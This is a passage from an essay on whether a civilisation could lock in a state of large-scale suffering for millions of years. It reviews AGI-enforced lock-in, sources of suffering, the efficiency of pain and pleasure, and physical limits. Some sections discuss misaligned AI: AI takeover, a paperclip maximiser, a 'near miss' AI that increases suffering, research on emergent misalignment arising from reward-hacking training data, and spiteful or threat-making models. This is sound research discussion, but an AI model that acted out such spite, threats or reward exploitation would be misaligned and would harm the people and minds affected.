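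In a 2008 post on the economics website Econlib, Caplan repeats his estimate from the chapter of a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. The older 80,000 Hours profile wrongly describes this as a 5% risk of "perpetual" totalitarianism, which is a much stronger claim.

The newer article from 80,000 Hours roughly estimates the risk of entrenchment in the next century at 0.3%. It multiplies a 25% chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that someone then tries it, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. If the risk were the same in each of the next ten centuries, it would add up to about 3%, not far from Caplan's figure. But the two estimates differ slightly in what they measure, because 80,000 Hours also counts a regime that entrenches itself in one large country. Neither estimate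 covers a million years, and a regime could last a thousand years with an exit rate hundreds of times too high for it to last a million.

### The argument of "AGI and Lock-in"

The most detailed case that a society could stay in one state for millions of years is "AGI and Lock-in" (2022) by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do practically any mental work a person can, including all the tasks an institution needs to survive. They argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. They do not claim that anyone is likely to build such institutions.

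The argument begins with how to store a goal. A written constitution preserves its drafters' words but not their opinions about cases they never imagined, so later generations have to interpret it. An AGI with the drafters' values could judge new cases, and so could a brain emulation, a working computer model of a particular person's brain. Digital error correction would make corruption of the stored mind extremely unlikely, even over millions of years, and copies in many places would protect it from accidents.

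The institution must also act on the goal. At present it has to employ people, who always have other desires. AI systems might be more reliable, because their makers could design them without competing desires, test them in simulated emergencies, and perhaps read their thoughts. But nobody yet knows how to reliably give advanced AI a goal, which is called the alignment problem. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suspect that people could solve it with enough time and effort. They add that if people keep building more capable systems without solving it, the likely result is a world controlled by misaligned AIs rather than a return to ordinary human history.

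Even a well-designed AI might change its values as it learned about the world. To prevent this, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original mind for each important decision and tell the copy only what it needed to know. It could brief several copies in different ways and have them discuss the case, or let a large number of AIs vote. Voting would remove random errors but not an error that most of the voters shared. As a last resort, the institution could keep its AIs away from any question that might unsettle them. In the extreme case, this would mean an end to philosophy, or to all technological progress. Without that progress, the institution might be unable to escape from Earth before the planet became uninhabitable. Finnveden and his co-authors think it "more likely than not" that an institution with all these options could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted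 to.

The last part of the argument concerns threats from outside. They assume that the institution already has unchallenged economic and military power, for instance because most of the world's great powers agreed to set it up. It could survive natural disasters by spreading its resources widely and using energy sources that don't depend on sunlight. It could watch potential enemies closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power, or leaving to settle space on their own. Their best guess is that such an institution could keep its dominance, barring encounters with alien civilisations, the eventual end of usable resources, and physical events that affect the whole universe.

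Some of these steps are more certain than others. Copying a file without errors is routine, but nobody has ever kept the values of a learning mind constant for even a century. Suppose there is a 70% chance that alignment is solvable, a 70% chance that drift is preventable, and a 70% chance that a dominant institution can hold off its enemies. If these are independent, the chance that all three are true is about 34%. That is still surprisingly high for something that could last a million years, but it leaves out whether a dominant institution will ever exist and whether it will want to preserve itself in this way.

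The methods would work equally well for good and bad goals. The examples in "AGI and Lock-in" include a guarantee that future decisions are democratic, a ban on certain weapons, and permanent reverence for a particular religion. The argument does not show that a society preserved this way would contain large-scale suffering.

### MacAskill's mechanisms

William MacAskill builds on this argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He grants that civilisation has always been in flux but denies that it must remain so, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably only until it settles into a slot.

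His first mechanism is an AGI that enforces a constitution, much as in "AGI and Lock-in". He adds that this does not require a single world power, because two countries could sign a treaty and build it into all of their military and police AIs, as long as each could check that the other had done so.

Rulers might also stop dying. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, or to train a close imitation of it, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers who do die could still choose the values of later generations. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs, whose makers will decide what they want. AIs made to support the regime would do so sincerely, so it would need neither terror nor surveillance, and there would be none of the secret sceptics who worried Caplan.

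People might even make their own opinions permanent. Someone with precise control over her own mind could make herself permanently certain of her religion or loyal to her party, and add a wish never to reverse the change. MacAskill suspects that this would appeal to more than just fanatics, since people could face strong social pressure to prove their loyalty to the prevailing morality.

The remaining mechanisms would reduce disruption from outside. At technological maturity, the point where people have discovered practically everything they ever will, no new invention could upset the social order. If a few actors held most of the world's power, competition between countries and ideologies might end. If defence became much easier than attack, even weak powers could hold their territory indefinitely. MacAskill thinks whole star systems might be this easy to defend, in which case whoever was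 strongest when the settlement of space began might keep most of space's resources permanently.

These mechanisms preserve different things. An AGI that enforces a constitution could keep a society's laws the same for a million years. Defence-dominance would only keep the same groups, or their heirs, in possession of the same stars, while their laws and customs might change completely. MacAskill accepts this because he follows Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman in defining a feature as locked in once there is much less doubt about how it will turn out in the long run. Formation Research's *What is lock-in* instead defines lock-in as a feature of the world that stays stable for a long time, which is closer to a low exit rate. A society can be locked in by the first definition and still keep changing. For example, it might matter a great deal in the long run whether America or China came to dominate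 the world, even if the winner's system of government later changed completely.

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. This estimate is a personal judgement, not the result of a model, and it fits very different predictions. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. The variance falls by a third if events by 2100 move the chance of the good outcome to either 79% or 21%. It also falls by a third on average if there is a one-in-three chance that this century settles the outcome completely and a two-in-three chance that it settles nothing. The estimate does not mean, in either case, that a third of possible futures would be frozen.

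### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime could eventually secure power for a million years even if it lacked the means to do so when it first took over. MacAskill imagines a world government that is very likely to stay in power for 10 years. In that time it finds a way to secure the next 20, and it uses those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Suppose the government has a 5% risk of losing power in its first ten years. If the risk stayed at 5% per decade, the government would rule for about 195 years on average, much like the states in Scheffer's sample. But if the risk were 5% over the first 10 years, 5% over the next 20, and so on, with each period twice as long as the last, the government would have about a 42% chance of lasting more than a million years, since that takes 17 periods and 0.95^17 is about 0.42.

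| Risk of losing power | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|
| 5% in every decade | practically 0 |
| 20% in each period, with each period twice as long as the last | 2% |
| 5% in each period, with each period twice as long as the last | 42% |
| 5% in the first period, then half the previous risk, with each period twice as long as the last | 90% |

In the last case, the regime would have about a 90% chance of surviving to any future date, however distant. In the two cases above it, the regime is certain to fall eventually, though that might take an extremely long time.

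The numbers depend on whether rulers can make themselves safer at this pace. Past states became more likely to end during their first two centuries, whereas escape velocity requires that risk to fall. MacAskill would presumably answer that no past ruler had AGI within reach. He argues that a group might secure lasting influence before the necessary technology exists, if it can hold on until then. The founders of the United States, for instance, may have done this if their constitution shapes the institutions that AGI eventually enforces.

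### Which claims depend on advanced AI

| Mechanism | Source of change it would remove | Need for advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enforced institutions | Officials who reinterpret or abandon the rules | Essential |
| Immortality | Succession | Essential for digital rulers, but not for longer human lives |
| Designed successors | Differences between generations | Essential for AI successors, but not for genetically engineered children |
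| Self-modification | Changes of mind | Easiest for digital minds, though brain science might make it possible for humans |
| Technological maturity | New inventions | Not essential, but AI could bring it much sooner |
| Global hegemony | Foreign competition | Not essential, but a lead in AI is a likely way to achieve it |
| Defence-dominance | Conquest | Not essential |

Caplan's argument doesn't require AI, but his estimate is for regimes lasting a thousand years. The case for millions of years relies much more on machines, because a regime that depends on human officials would have to win the loyalty of tens of thousands of generations. Longer lives would reduce that number, and genetic engineering might make each generation more obedient, but neither offers a safeguard comparable to an exact copy of the original mind.

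MacAskill's timetable for lock-in depends on AI, even for mechanisms that don't involve it. He expects AGI to speed up technological progress so much that developments that might otherwise be centuries away could arrive within decades. As a rough guide, he cites forecasts on Metaculus, which at the time put the chance of AGI at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. If AGI took much longer, lock-in this century would be far less likely, but it might still happen later.

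Formation Research distinguishes between lock-ins that people bring about alone, those they bring about with AI, and those that AI systems lead. It knows of no actual example of the last two. Its examples of the first are the regimes of Hitler, Stalin and Mussolini, which do not fit its definition very well because none of them lasted long.

A bad state could also persist without a ruler who wants to preserve it. Ord uses the term "undesired dystopia" for a world that its inhabitants don't want but cannot coordinate to change. For example, rival powers might be stuck in an arms race that none of them could safely leave first. This would not require AI either. But without anyone to defend it, such a state could end as soon as its inhabitants found a way to cooperate, so it is harder to see why it would last for millions of years.

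### Objections

Baumann doubts that values could become fixed in the foreseeable future because he thinks this would require a radically different structure of society. MacAskill could agree, since a society in which soldiers, officials and perhaps most citizens are machines built to order would be radically different from any that has existed. Their disagreement is therefore largely about whether such a society is foreseeable, which depends on how soon AGI arrives and what it can do.

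Baumann also noted that some value systems object to their own preservation or positively value change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that perhaps almost nobody would create an institution they could not later alter if they changed their minds. MacAskill replies that attempts to entrench power and ideology are common throughout history, such as the crusade that wiped out the Cathars and Stalin's purges. Someone who has secured power for a while will naturally want a little more time, if only to keep it from people with worse values. Immortal rulers would not even need an ideology to motivate them, because they would enjoy the benefits themselves. This is a good reason to expect attempts at entrenchment, but weaker evidence that anyone would choose to make a goal irreversible. An immortal ruler who only wants to stay in power would still want to be free to change his mind about everything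 else.

As long as societies compete, those that freeze their values could plausibly lose out eventually to those that keep adapting, but a world government would have no competitors. Finnveden and his co-authors also suggest that advanced AIs might be equally good at gathering resources and fighting wars whatever their final goals were. If so, a society could constantly update its weapons and science while keeping the same purpose.

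The speed of light would also make it hard to control a society spread across many stars. Even neighbouring stars are usually several light-years apart, and an order would take about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. A distant rebellion could succeed long before the capital heard of it, let alone responded. Settlements this isolated might drift apart, as languages and species do.

Central control may not be necessary, however. Spacecraft could carry the same AGI to every star system, with the means to enforce its goals locally, and each copy could check itself against the original without consulting anyone. A regime that did not trust its copies could refuse to settle other stars and forbid anyone else to do so. This would prevent divergence but also keep the population, and therefore any suffering, far below what a galaxy could hold.

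Some settlements would probably diverge anyway. Suppose there are a million of them, all in the same bad state, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of leaving that state each year. On average, about one would leave in the first year, so the settlements would soon stop being uniform. Yet after a million years, about 370,000 would still be in the original state. The rest would leave faster if settlements that had escaped could free their neighbours. But if star systems are as easy to defend as MacAskill suggests, they could not, because the bad settlements could keep their rescuers out.

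## Why would a lasting state contain large-scale suffering?

The methods that could entrench a society would preserve a kind one as well as a cruel one, so anyone who expects an entrenched state to contain large-scale suffering has to explain where the suffering would come from and why it would continue.

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts s-risks by their causes. Incidental s-risks are side effects of pursuing some other goal, agential s-risks come from people or machines that want to cause harm, and natural s-risks occur without any powerful agent. Baumann notes that scholars in the Middle Ages could hardly have foreseen the atomic bomb, and he offers his own examples as informed guesses that together may cover only a small fraction of all s-risks.

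### Suffering as a by-product

People who cause incidental suffering are either indifferent to it or unwilling to make the sacrifices needed to avoid it. Factory farming works this way today, although Baumann does not call it an s-risk because he reserves the term for suffering several orders of magnitude greater than what exists now. DiGiovanni adds slavery, since slaveholders mostly wanted labour and ignored the harm to the people they enslaved. A future equivalent might be an enormous number of digital minds doing the computing work of an interstellar civilisation. Engineers would probably design these minds not to suffer if that were very easy, but if it were difficult or expensive, someone would have to care enough to do it anyway.

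Nobody knows whether such minds would need pain to learn. Baumann suggests that they might learn more efficiently with negative signals, since evolution uses pain, but a negative signal is not necessarily painful. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from numerical scores for its actions. If every attempt has the same number of steps, adding 10 to every score turns scores of -1 and 1 into 9 and 11 but leaves the best strategy unchanged. So if some learners do suffer, negative scores alone cannot be the reason.

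Research could cause suffering too. Tomasik imagines a superintelligent civilisation that simulates evolution on many kinds of planets to find out what aliens might exist, or an AI that prepares for war by simulating huge numbers of possible battles. If the simulations were detailed enough, the animals and soldiers in them might feel pain. DiGiovanni points out that whoever ran them might leave the pain in to keep the results accurate or to save effort. The need for accuracy makes simulations harder to reform than farms, because meat can be grown without an animal, but evolution can't be simulated accurately without hunger or predators.

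Baumann also mentions entertainment. Crowds once watched gladiators and public executions, and many people now enjoy violent games, which are harmless as long as the characters feel nothing.

Large-scale suffering doesn't require human cruelty, or even human values. A standard thought experiment in AI safety concerns a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Tomasik argues that if the machine were generally intelligent, it would still have reason to do science, experiment on sentient creatures and build large numbers of possibly sentient robots to run its factories. It would be indifferent to any suffering this caused.

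### Cruelty, punishment and threats

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) discuss leaders who are unusually manipulative, narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic. Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They suspect such people are overrepresented among political, military and business leaders, because they often crave power and may be better at getting it. If a sadistic dictator controlled the whole world and used advanced technology to live forever, nobody would be left to restrain him.

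Althaus and Baumann admit the evidence is limited. Political instability and extremist ideology may explain atrocities better than a leader's personality does, and historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm. Mao reportedly enjoyed watching torture, but most of the people who died in his Great Leap Forward starved. Even under a malevolent ruler, much of the suffering can be a by-product of policy.

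A ruler who is not a sadist might still inflict suffering deliberately. *What is malevolence?* describes dark traits as compatible with moral convictions. Many people without such traits believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence requires. DiGiovanni thinks this belief is relatively likely to survive into the far future because it appears throughout history. He adds that dictators might punish people harshly to display their power. Such punishments could help keep a regime in place only if its subjects were able to disobey, so a regime that could build loyal AIs, as MacAskill imagines, would have little need for them.

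Threats are another possible source of deliberate suffering. In a conflict, one side might threaten to create suffering because the other side cares about it, then carry out the threat if the other side refuses to give in. Both sides would have preferred to avoid this outcome, as in many wars, which happen anyway because each side misjudges the other's strength or cannot trust its promises. DiGiovanni expects similar failures between AIs with different goals. Still, the suffering is unlikely to last millions of years, because inflicting it uses resources and achieves nothing once the dispute is over. For it to last that long, either the conflict would have to continue or a machine would have to carry out a punishment that nobody could stop.

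An AI could also come to want suffering for its own sake. Training might happen to favour spiteful behaviour, or an AI might learn vengefulness from human writing. DiGiovanni also describes a "near miss", in which a small error makes an AI meant to reduce suffering increase it. OpenAI had a minor case of this kind in 2019, when a bug trained a language model to produce the outputs that people rated poorly. Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, so an AI with a random goal is unlikely to seek it. An AI that almost shares human values is more dangerous in this respect, because its goals already concern suffering.

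Recent experiments provide some evidence that AI systems can develop harmful tendencies by accident. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes its work on "emergent misalignment", in which a language model given further training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to act maliciously in general. The organisation's researchers found that this can happen when the training examples show a model exploiting flaws in how its work is scored and, in one case study, when the examples contained no bad behaviour. They also worked on inoculation prompting, a simple remedy that can prevent the effect.

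The Center's *Model Persona Research Agenda* gives particular attention to spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness. Its *Measurement Research Agenda* adds tendencies to make large threats and escalate conflicts. In unpublished work, the Center has investigated whether training on zero-sum games makes models spiteful. This research concerns how malicious tendencies arise in present-day language models. It provides no evidence about whether a powerful AI would keep such a tendency for a million years, which depends on how stable its goals are.

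### Wild animals on new worlds

Wild animals suffer from hunger, disease, injury and predators without human involvement. Baumann would call this a natural s-risk if it happened on an astronomical scale, for instance because animals had evolved on many planets. He finds natural s-risks less worrying than the other kinds, because nobody has observed life beyond Earth and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering. If humans took wild animals to other planets, he would class this as an incidental s-risk, though the animals would suffer in much the same way.

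People could spread wildlife by terraforming (making a planet habitable) or by directed panspermia (sending simple organisms to start life elsewhere). Tomasik thinks terraforming may not matter much. It would take at least thousands of years, and he expects human-level digital minds, which do not need habitable planets, within a few hundred years at most. He worries more about panspermia in the long term, since a small capsule of organisms is easier to send than a probe that could find and help suffering animals.

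Life on a seeded planet would not need a civilisation to maintain it, just as life on Earth did not. If a civilisation filled a million planets with animals and then collapsed, the animals would continue to live and die as before. Capsules of microbes would take much longer to lead to suffering. Life on Earth consisted mostly of single cells for around three billion years before animals appeared, and on many planets they might never appear.

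A surviving civilisation might also leave the animals alone. DiGiovanni suggests it might not care about them, might have other priorities, or might fear making things worse. Better forecasting would weaken the last reason, but the other two could persist as long as the civilisation's values did. Some people value untouched nature and might object to any interference.

Tomasik considers whether space travel could instead reduce natural suffering. The philosopher David Pearce coined the phrase "cosmic rescue missions" for expeditions that would help suffering animals on other planets. But nobody has found any such animals, and Tomasik suspects that most alien life would resemble bacteria or plants. Similarly, he thinks humans who met an alien civilisation might persuade it to treat simulated minds better, but they would also run simulations of their own. Those might be more likely to contain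 suffering, because humans would tend to simulate creatures like themselves.

His broader argument concerns energy. Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the sun's output. A civilisation that used all of the sun's output for computation would increase total suffering unless it produced about two billion times less suffering per unit of energy than life on Earth does. Its computations might involve no feelings at all, but if even a tiny share of them did, total suffering could easily exceed anything in nature.

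### Risk factors

Since any particular scenario is speculative, Baumann also looks for conditions that would make many s-risks more likely or more severe. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks*, he compares these conditions to inadequate governance, which can prevent an effective response to a disaster without causing any specific one. The first factor he discusses is advanced technology. DiGiovanni names space settlement, vast computing resources controlled by those willing to cause suffering, and the lock-in of values. *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* distinguishes between the power of sadists, the power of agents with other dangerous preferences, and the ability of either group to keep control of the long-term future.

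These factors are worst in combination. A sadist in the Bronze Age could torment only the people he could capture, and only until he died. A sadist with enough computing power and a way to entrench his rule might create any number of victims and never have to stop. Malevolent leaders can also make other risk factors worse. Althaus and Baumann are only somewhat confident, but they expect such leaders to encourage extremism, increase the risk of war between great powers and act recklessly in a crisis.

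### What would let the suffering continue?

A harmful practice can end because its victims stop it, because other people stop it, or because it is no longer useful. The rates at which these happen add up. Suppose that, on average, victims would end a practice once in 500 years, reformers would end it once in 2,000 years, and inventors would make it useless once in 1,000 years. The practice would then last about 286 years on average. If the victims had no power at all, the average would rise only to about 667 years. For a practice to last a million years, reformers and inventors would also have to have almost no chance of ending it.

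Large-scale suffering can therefore last only if it helps to maintain the social order or at least doesn't disrupt it. This is easiest when those who suffer have no power to change that order. Enslaved people in Haiti ended slavery there by force, but farm animals depend entirely on human sympathy for any reform. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* describes a more extreme case, in which trillions of digital minds suffer inside useful programs, "unable to advocate for themselves". Such minds might not even be able to show that something was wrong.

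Some suffering is necessary to the order that causes it, while other suffering continues only because nobody removes it.

| Source of suffering | Does the order need it? | What could end it without ending the order? |
|---|---|---|
| Terror against subjects | Yes, if they could otherwise disobey | Subjects designed to be loyal |
| Digital workers that suffer | Only if painless workers would be impossible or much less useful | A cheap, painless design |
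| Detailed simulations | Only if the order depends on the results | Another way to get the same information |
| A ruler's sadism | No, but the ruler protects it | A change in the ruler's wishes |
| Wild animals on seeded planets | No | A decision to intervene |

If a society depends on suffering, its rulers have a reason to maintain that suffering, but this dependence can also give the victims some power. Slaves and forced labourers can harm the society by working slowly, sabotaging machines or revolting. A digital worker might lack this power if its makers had designed it to want only to do its task, but it could still suffer while working willingly.

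Suffering is easier to end when a society does not depend on it, because ending it does not require overthrowing the society. The society could replace its painful programs with painless ones and otherwise stay the same. So suffering may not last even in a very stable society. But if nobody in power notices the suffering or cares about it, the society may never consider ending it.

### The argument from laziness

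The most direct argument against lasting suffering is that technology will make it unnecessary. Ben West (2017), in *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good*, attributes the argument to an anonymous effective altruist who changed his mind over lunch in 2014. West had thought that the future would probably be bad because the number of farmed animals was growing much faster than the human population. The argument has three main premises:

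1. People are generally lazy rather than evil, so they cause suffering only when it saves them effort.
2. The most efficient ways of doing things don't seem to involve suffering, so better technology will tend to replace the methods that do.
3. People will make a small effort to prevent suffering, and technology will keep reducing the effort required.

West concludes that there will be less net suffering and that the future will be good, though he does not consider this a conclusive argument against s-risks.

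The first premise describes most people fairly well. Some consumers pay extra for slave-free chocolate, and West knows of no large group that pays extra for chocolate made by slaves. A commenter on his essay objected that people had often tortured others unnecessarily, for instance for religious reasons. West replied that a desire for power explained such cases better than a desire for suffering. He may be right, but this doesn't help his argument much, because a ruler who tortures people to stay in power is not acting out of laziness. We also can't infer much from the average consumer's behaviour about someone who has taken over the world, particularly if Althaus and Baumann are right about who tends to seek power.

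Another reader was more concerned about misguided kindness. People who love nature might spread wild animals to other planets without thinking about how those animals would live. West guessed that they would change their minds if they reflected on the conflict between conservation and preventing suffering. Even if West is right, they might send the capsules first.

The second premise is the most disputed. West notes that cars and trucks replaced horses and mules, and that industrial machinery made slavery less necessary in part of the United States. He expects meat grown without animals to replace factory farming likewise. Buhler (2023), in *Future technological progress does NOT correlate with methods that involve less suffering*, replies that suffering didn't make the old methods inefficient. Mules and enslaved people tire, fall ill and need food, so machines would have outperformed them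 even if they had felt nothing. The link between suffering and inefficiency may have been a lucky coincidence, and it need not hold for digital minds without these physical limitations.

West answered with the example of Quicksort, a standard method for sorting a list. He was fairly confident that Quicksort did not suffer and that a sorting program that did suffer would be slower. He didn't know whether this also held for more complex programs, but he would have been surprised if Buhler were more than 90% confident that it didn't.

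Buhler accepted that suffering might be an inefficient way to motivate a program, but he was concerned about cases where suffering serves another purpose, such as experiments that require a sentient subject. West replied that a few such cases would not make the future bad on balance, since that would require most computation to involve suffering. But s-risks don't require the future to be bad on balance. A tiny share of a vast amount of computation could contain more suffering than all of history, even if the rest of the future were excellent.

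West has become less confident in the premise. In 2023 he wrote that he had become more worried that suffering might be useful, and gave the example of a paperclip-making AI that works best because it is "really sad about the lack of paperclips". Buhler did not find this example very convincing. In *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness*, Tomasik asks whether a mind could be motivated entirely by different degrees of pleasure. He remains very confused about this, and doubts that future machines would be built that way out of altruism even if it were possible.

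Physical needs also limit how badly people can treat animals on factory farms. Another reader pointed out to Buhler that farms eventually lose money as conditions worsen, because too many animals become ill or die. Buhler agreed, but replied that this limit comes from the animals' bodies, not their suffering. It would disappear if someone engineered animals or digital workers to stay productive however miserable they were.

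Buhler tentatively accepts the third premise, though he considers it weak on its own. People will use resources to prevent suffering only if they know about it and think it matters. They might not for digital minds or wild animals on distant planets. They may also be less generous when competing for survival. One reader suggested that technology had widened people's moral concern by making resources less scarce, and that concern for digital minds might therefore be weakest during an arms race or the early settlement of space.

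Total suffering also might not fall if suffering became easier to prevent. If average suffering per individual fell to a thousandth of its present level while the population grew a millionfold, total suffering would increase a thousandfold.

Finally, the argument assumes that technology will keep improving, and technology often makes things worse before it makes them better. The cotton gin made slavery more profitable in the American South. West notes that chickens had to spend time outside to get enough vitamin D until farmers could give them synthetic vitamins and keep them indoors for life. If a society stopped all invention at such a point in order to preserve itself, as some proposed methods of entrenchment would require, it might never discover the painless alternative, and people would then keep using the existing methods out of laziness.

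### Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?

West's argument is mostly about suffering that people cause while pursuing something else. Carl Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, considers a future in which some people deliberately produce as much pleasure or pain as possible. He calls computing hardware that produces the most pleasure per unit of energy "hedonium", and hardware that produces the most pain per unit of energy "dolorium". If a civilisation used a substantial part of a galaxy's energy for either, the feelings of ordinary humans and animals would hardly affect the total amount of pleasure and pain.

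Shulman assumes by default that hedonium (matter optimized for pleasure) and dolorium (matter optimized for suffering) would be equally efficient. Human pain may be able to reach greater intensity than human pleasure, but he attributes this to evolution, since a fatal injury prevents far more offspring than a single mating can produce. An engineer trying to maximize pleasure or suffering would not have to copy this imbalance. If Shulman is right, even mild benevolence might make the future good on balance, because people would only need to produce moderately more hedonium than dolorium.

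Suppose a civilisation spends 1% of its energy on hedonium and 0.01% on dolorium. It would produce a hundred times as much pleasure as pain if the two are equally efficient, but ten times as much pain as pleasure if dolorium is a thousand times as efficient.

The commenter Gwern objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so if pain corresponds to disorder and pleasure to order, pleasure should be harder to create and maintain. Shulman replied that evolution linked pain to damage because this helped animals survive, and that artificial minds would not need the same link. Gwern's objection is much weaker for a mind whose pleasure does not depend on anything outside it than for one that is happy only when the world is actually as it wants, which would require someone to put the world in order first.

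Knutsson (2017) doubts that it makes sense to ask whether pleasure or pain is more energy-efficient. He compares this to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, which nobody could answer without defining a unit of each. One proposed unit of pleasure or pain is the smallest difference that a person can notice, but it is unclear what this would mean for a fish, let alone a future computer. He adds that Shulman leaves out the cost of developing the hardware. Even if hardware for pleasure and hardware for pain were equally efficient to run, the hardware for pain might be easier to build.

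The symmetry between extreme pleasure and extreme pain might also fail for a reason unrelated to engineering. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection*, Magnus Vinding discusses the view that people mainly seek relief from unmet needs and desires. If this is right, complete contentment may be the best possible state, and there may be no extreme pleasure to match extreme pain.

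Another commenter, Hedonic Treader, suspected that competition would keep both substances rare, since anyone who spent resources on them would fall behind rivals who spent everything on growth. He also thought they would tend to appear together, because if a powerful group wanted to fill the galaxy with pleasure, its rivals could extort resources from it by threatening to create pain. Someone else asked whether promises of extreme pleasure might be just as common as threats. Shulman's question matters most to people who think pleasure can make up for pain, since the efficiency of hedonium is irrelevant to anyone concerned only with the amount of suffering.

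### Can artificial minds suffer?

Suffering subroutines, sentient simulations, digital workers and dolorium would involve suffering only if artificial minds can suffer. DiGiovanni notes that some theories of consciousness imply that they can, but that philosophers still disagree. Tomasik thinks it moderately likely that intelligent civilisations tend to be conscious, because consciousness seems useful for planning and understanding oneself. But he admits he may lack the imagination to picture intelligence without it.

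If artificial minds cannot suffer, these pathways disappear, but the Center for Reducing Suffering points out that humans could still oppress each other and exploit animals. For humans and animals to suffer in the largest numbers that writers on s-risks discuss, a great many planets would have to be inhabited, whereas digital minds might need only computers and energy.

A society might also wrongly conclude that its machines do not suffer. It could not rely on asking them, because their makers could have trained them to say they were content or felt nothing, whether or not that was true. If the machines did suffer, they would be powerless to change their condition, and potential reformers would not know that anything needed reform.

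## Would entropy, decay or collapse end such a state?

A bad state could end without anyone deciding to end it. Random damage could corrupt the goals or rules that hold it together, or its energy could run out. It might also fall into disorder because a society has far more ways to be disordered than ordered. Or the society could collapse or go extinct, as many societies and species have. Over a million years, only collapse and extinction look like serious obstacles to its survival, and they would threaten a good society just as much.

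### Random damage

Ink fades, radiation flips bits in computer memory, and people make mistakes when they copy documents. If a society took its goals from a stored record, such as a constitution or its founder's uploaded mind, enough damage to that record would eventually change those goals.

The usual remedy is to keep several copies, compare them regularly, and restore any copy that disagrees with the majority. Suppose each copy has a one in a thousand chance of failing between checks, and the copies fail independently. With three copies, the majority is lost only if at least two fail in the same interval. The probability of this is

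3 × (10^-3)^2 × (1 - 10^-3) + (10^-3)^3 ≈ 3 × 10^-6

With five copies, at least three would have to fail together, which has a probability of about 10^-8. With seven, the probability is about 3.5 × 10^-11.

If the society checked once a year for a million years, three copies would not be enough, because a majority would fail in the same year about three times on average. With five copies, the chance of this ever happening would be about 1%, and with seven, about one in 30,000. Checking more often also helps, because it leaves less time for a second copy to fail before the first is repaired. With daily checks and the same yearly failure rate per copy, even three copies would have less than a 1% chance of losing their majority in a million years.

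This all assumes that the copies fail independently. Suppose there is also a one in 100,000 chance each year of an event that damages every copy at once, such as a sabotaged update or a war that reaches all the storage sites. The goal would then survive for at most about 100,000 years on average, however many copies the society kept. Storing the copies on different hardware in distant places makes shared failures less likely. This works better for passive records than for minds that have to interpret a goal, because identical minds share blind spots and different minds may disagree about what the goal requires.

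The economist Robin Hanson has a different worry, that large, complicated systems rot. After decades of patches, a computer program can become so tangled that every change breaks something else, and eventually it is easier to start again. Hanson thinks organisations and legal systems deteriorate in a similar way. Error correction would not prevent this, because the changes are deliberate.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Anders Sandberg, who studies the far future and the physical limits on civilisations, gave some evidence against inevitable decay. After 800 years, Oxford University's rulebook is ten centimetres thick rather than a metre, which he explains by saying that rules tend to reach a steady state. He cites a study of about a century of Stanford University's regulations, in which the university kept adding rules while old ones became irrelevant or were condensed. Cities seem to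 renew themselves even better. People still live in Jericho, arguably the oldest city.

Oxford and Jericho survived by changing almost everything about themselves, including their purpose, so they are weaker evidence that a society with a fixed goal could last. Such a society would have to preserve its goal while rebuilding its administration. "AGI and Lock-in" proposes using fresh copies of the original mind, which might preserve the goal, but rebuilding the rest of the administration would still be risky. If a society rebuilt every 200 years, with a 0.1% chance of losing control each time, it would last about 200,000 years on average. So rot probably matters more than noise, though nobody knows how often such a society would need rebuilding or how dangerous this would be.

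Random damage also doesn't tend to make a society kinder. A corrupted record might change the official religion but leave the farms and simulations running as before. Random damage would end the suffering only by luck, unlike moral revision, in which people change a goal because they judge it wrong.

### Running out of energy

Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of a closed system (roughly, its disorder) never decreases. A civilisation can still maintain order because it is an open system. It takes in free energy (energy that can do useful work), uses it to repair things, and releases waste heat into its surroundings. Life on Earth has done this for billions of years with sunlight. The second law limits how long a society can last only once it runs out of free energy or has nowhere to put its heat.

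Entropy, decay or collapse could take a very long time to end such a state. Most of the dates below come from Sandberg's interview with 80,000 Hours. The last comes from Krauss and Starkman's *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, which argues that a civilisation could collect only a finite amount of energy, even in a universe that expands forever.

| Event | Years from now | Million-year periods before then |
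|---|---|---|
| Earth becomes uninhabitable | about 10^9 | about 1,000 |
| The last stars burn out | 10^13 to 10^14 | 10 to 100 million |
| The Milky Way loses its stars | about 10^20 | about 10^14 |
| Protons decay, if they decay at all | more than 10^36 | more than 10^30 |
| A civilisation reaches the ultimate physical limits | more than 10^50 | more than 10^44 |

The first date applies only to a society that stays on Earth and does not protect it with something like a sunshade in space. A civilisation might also still have a source of energy after the stars burn out. Sandberg points out that it could drop matter towards a rapidly spinning black hole and collect the radiation the matter gives off as it falls in. This could release up to about 40% of the energy contained in the matter's mass, while hydrogen fusion releases less than 1%.

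The expansion of the universe limits a civilisation's size more than its lifespan. Krauss and Starkman calculate that if the expansion keeps accelerating as it does now, everything beyond our local supercluster of galaxies will disappear from view within just over two trillion years. A civilisation that had not left by then would have to live on the supercluster's resources. This would cap the total suffering it could cause, but at an enormous level.

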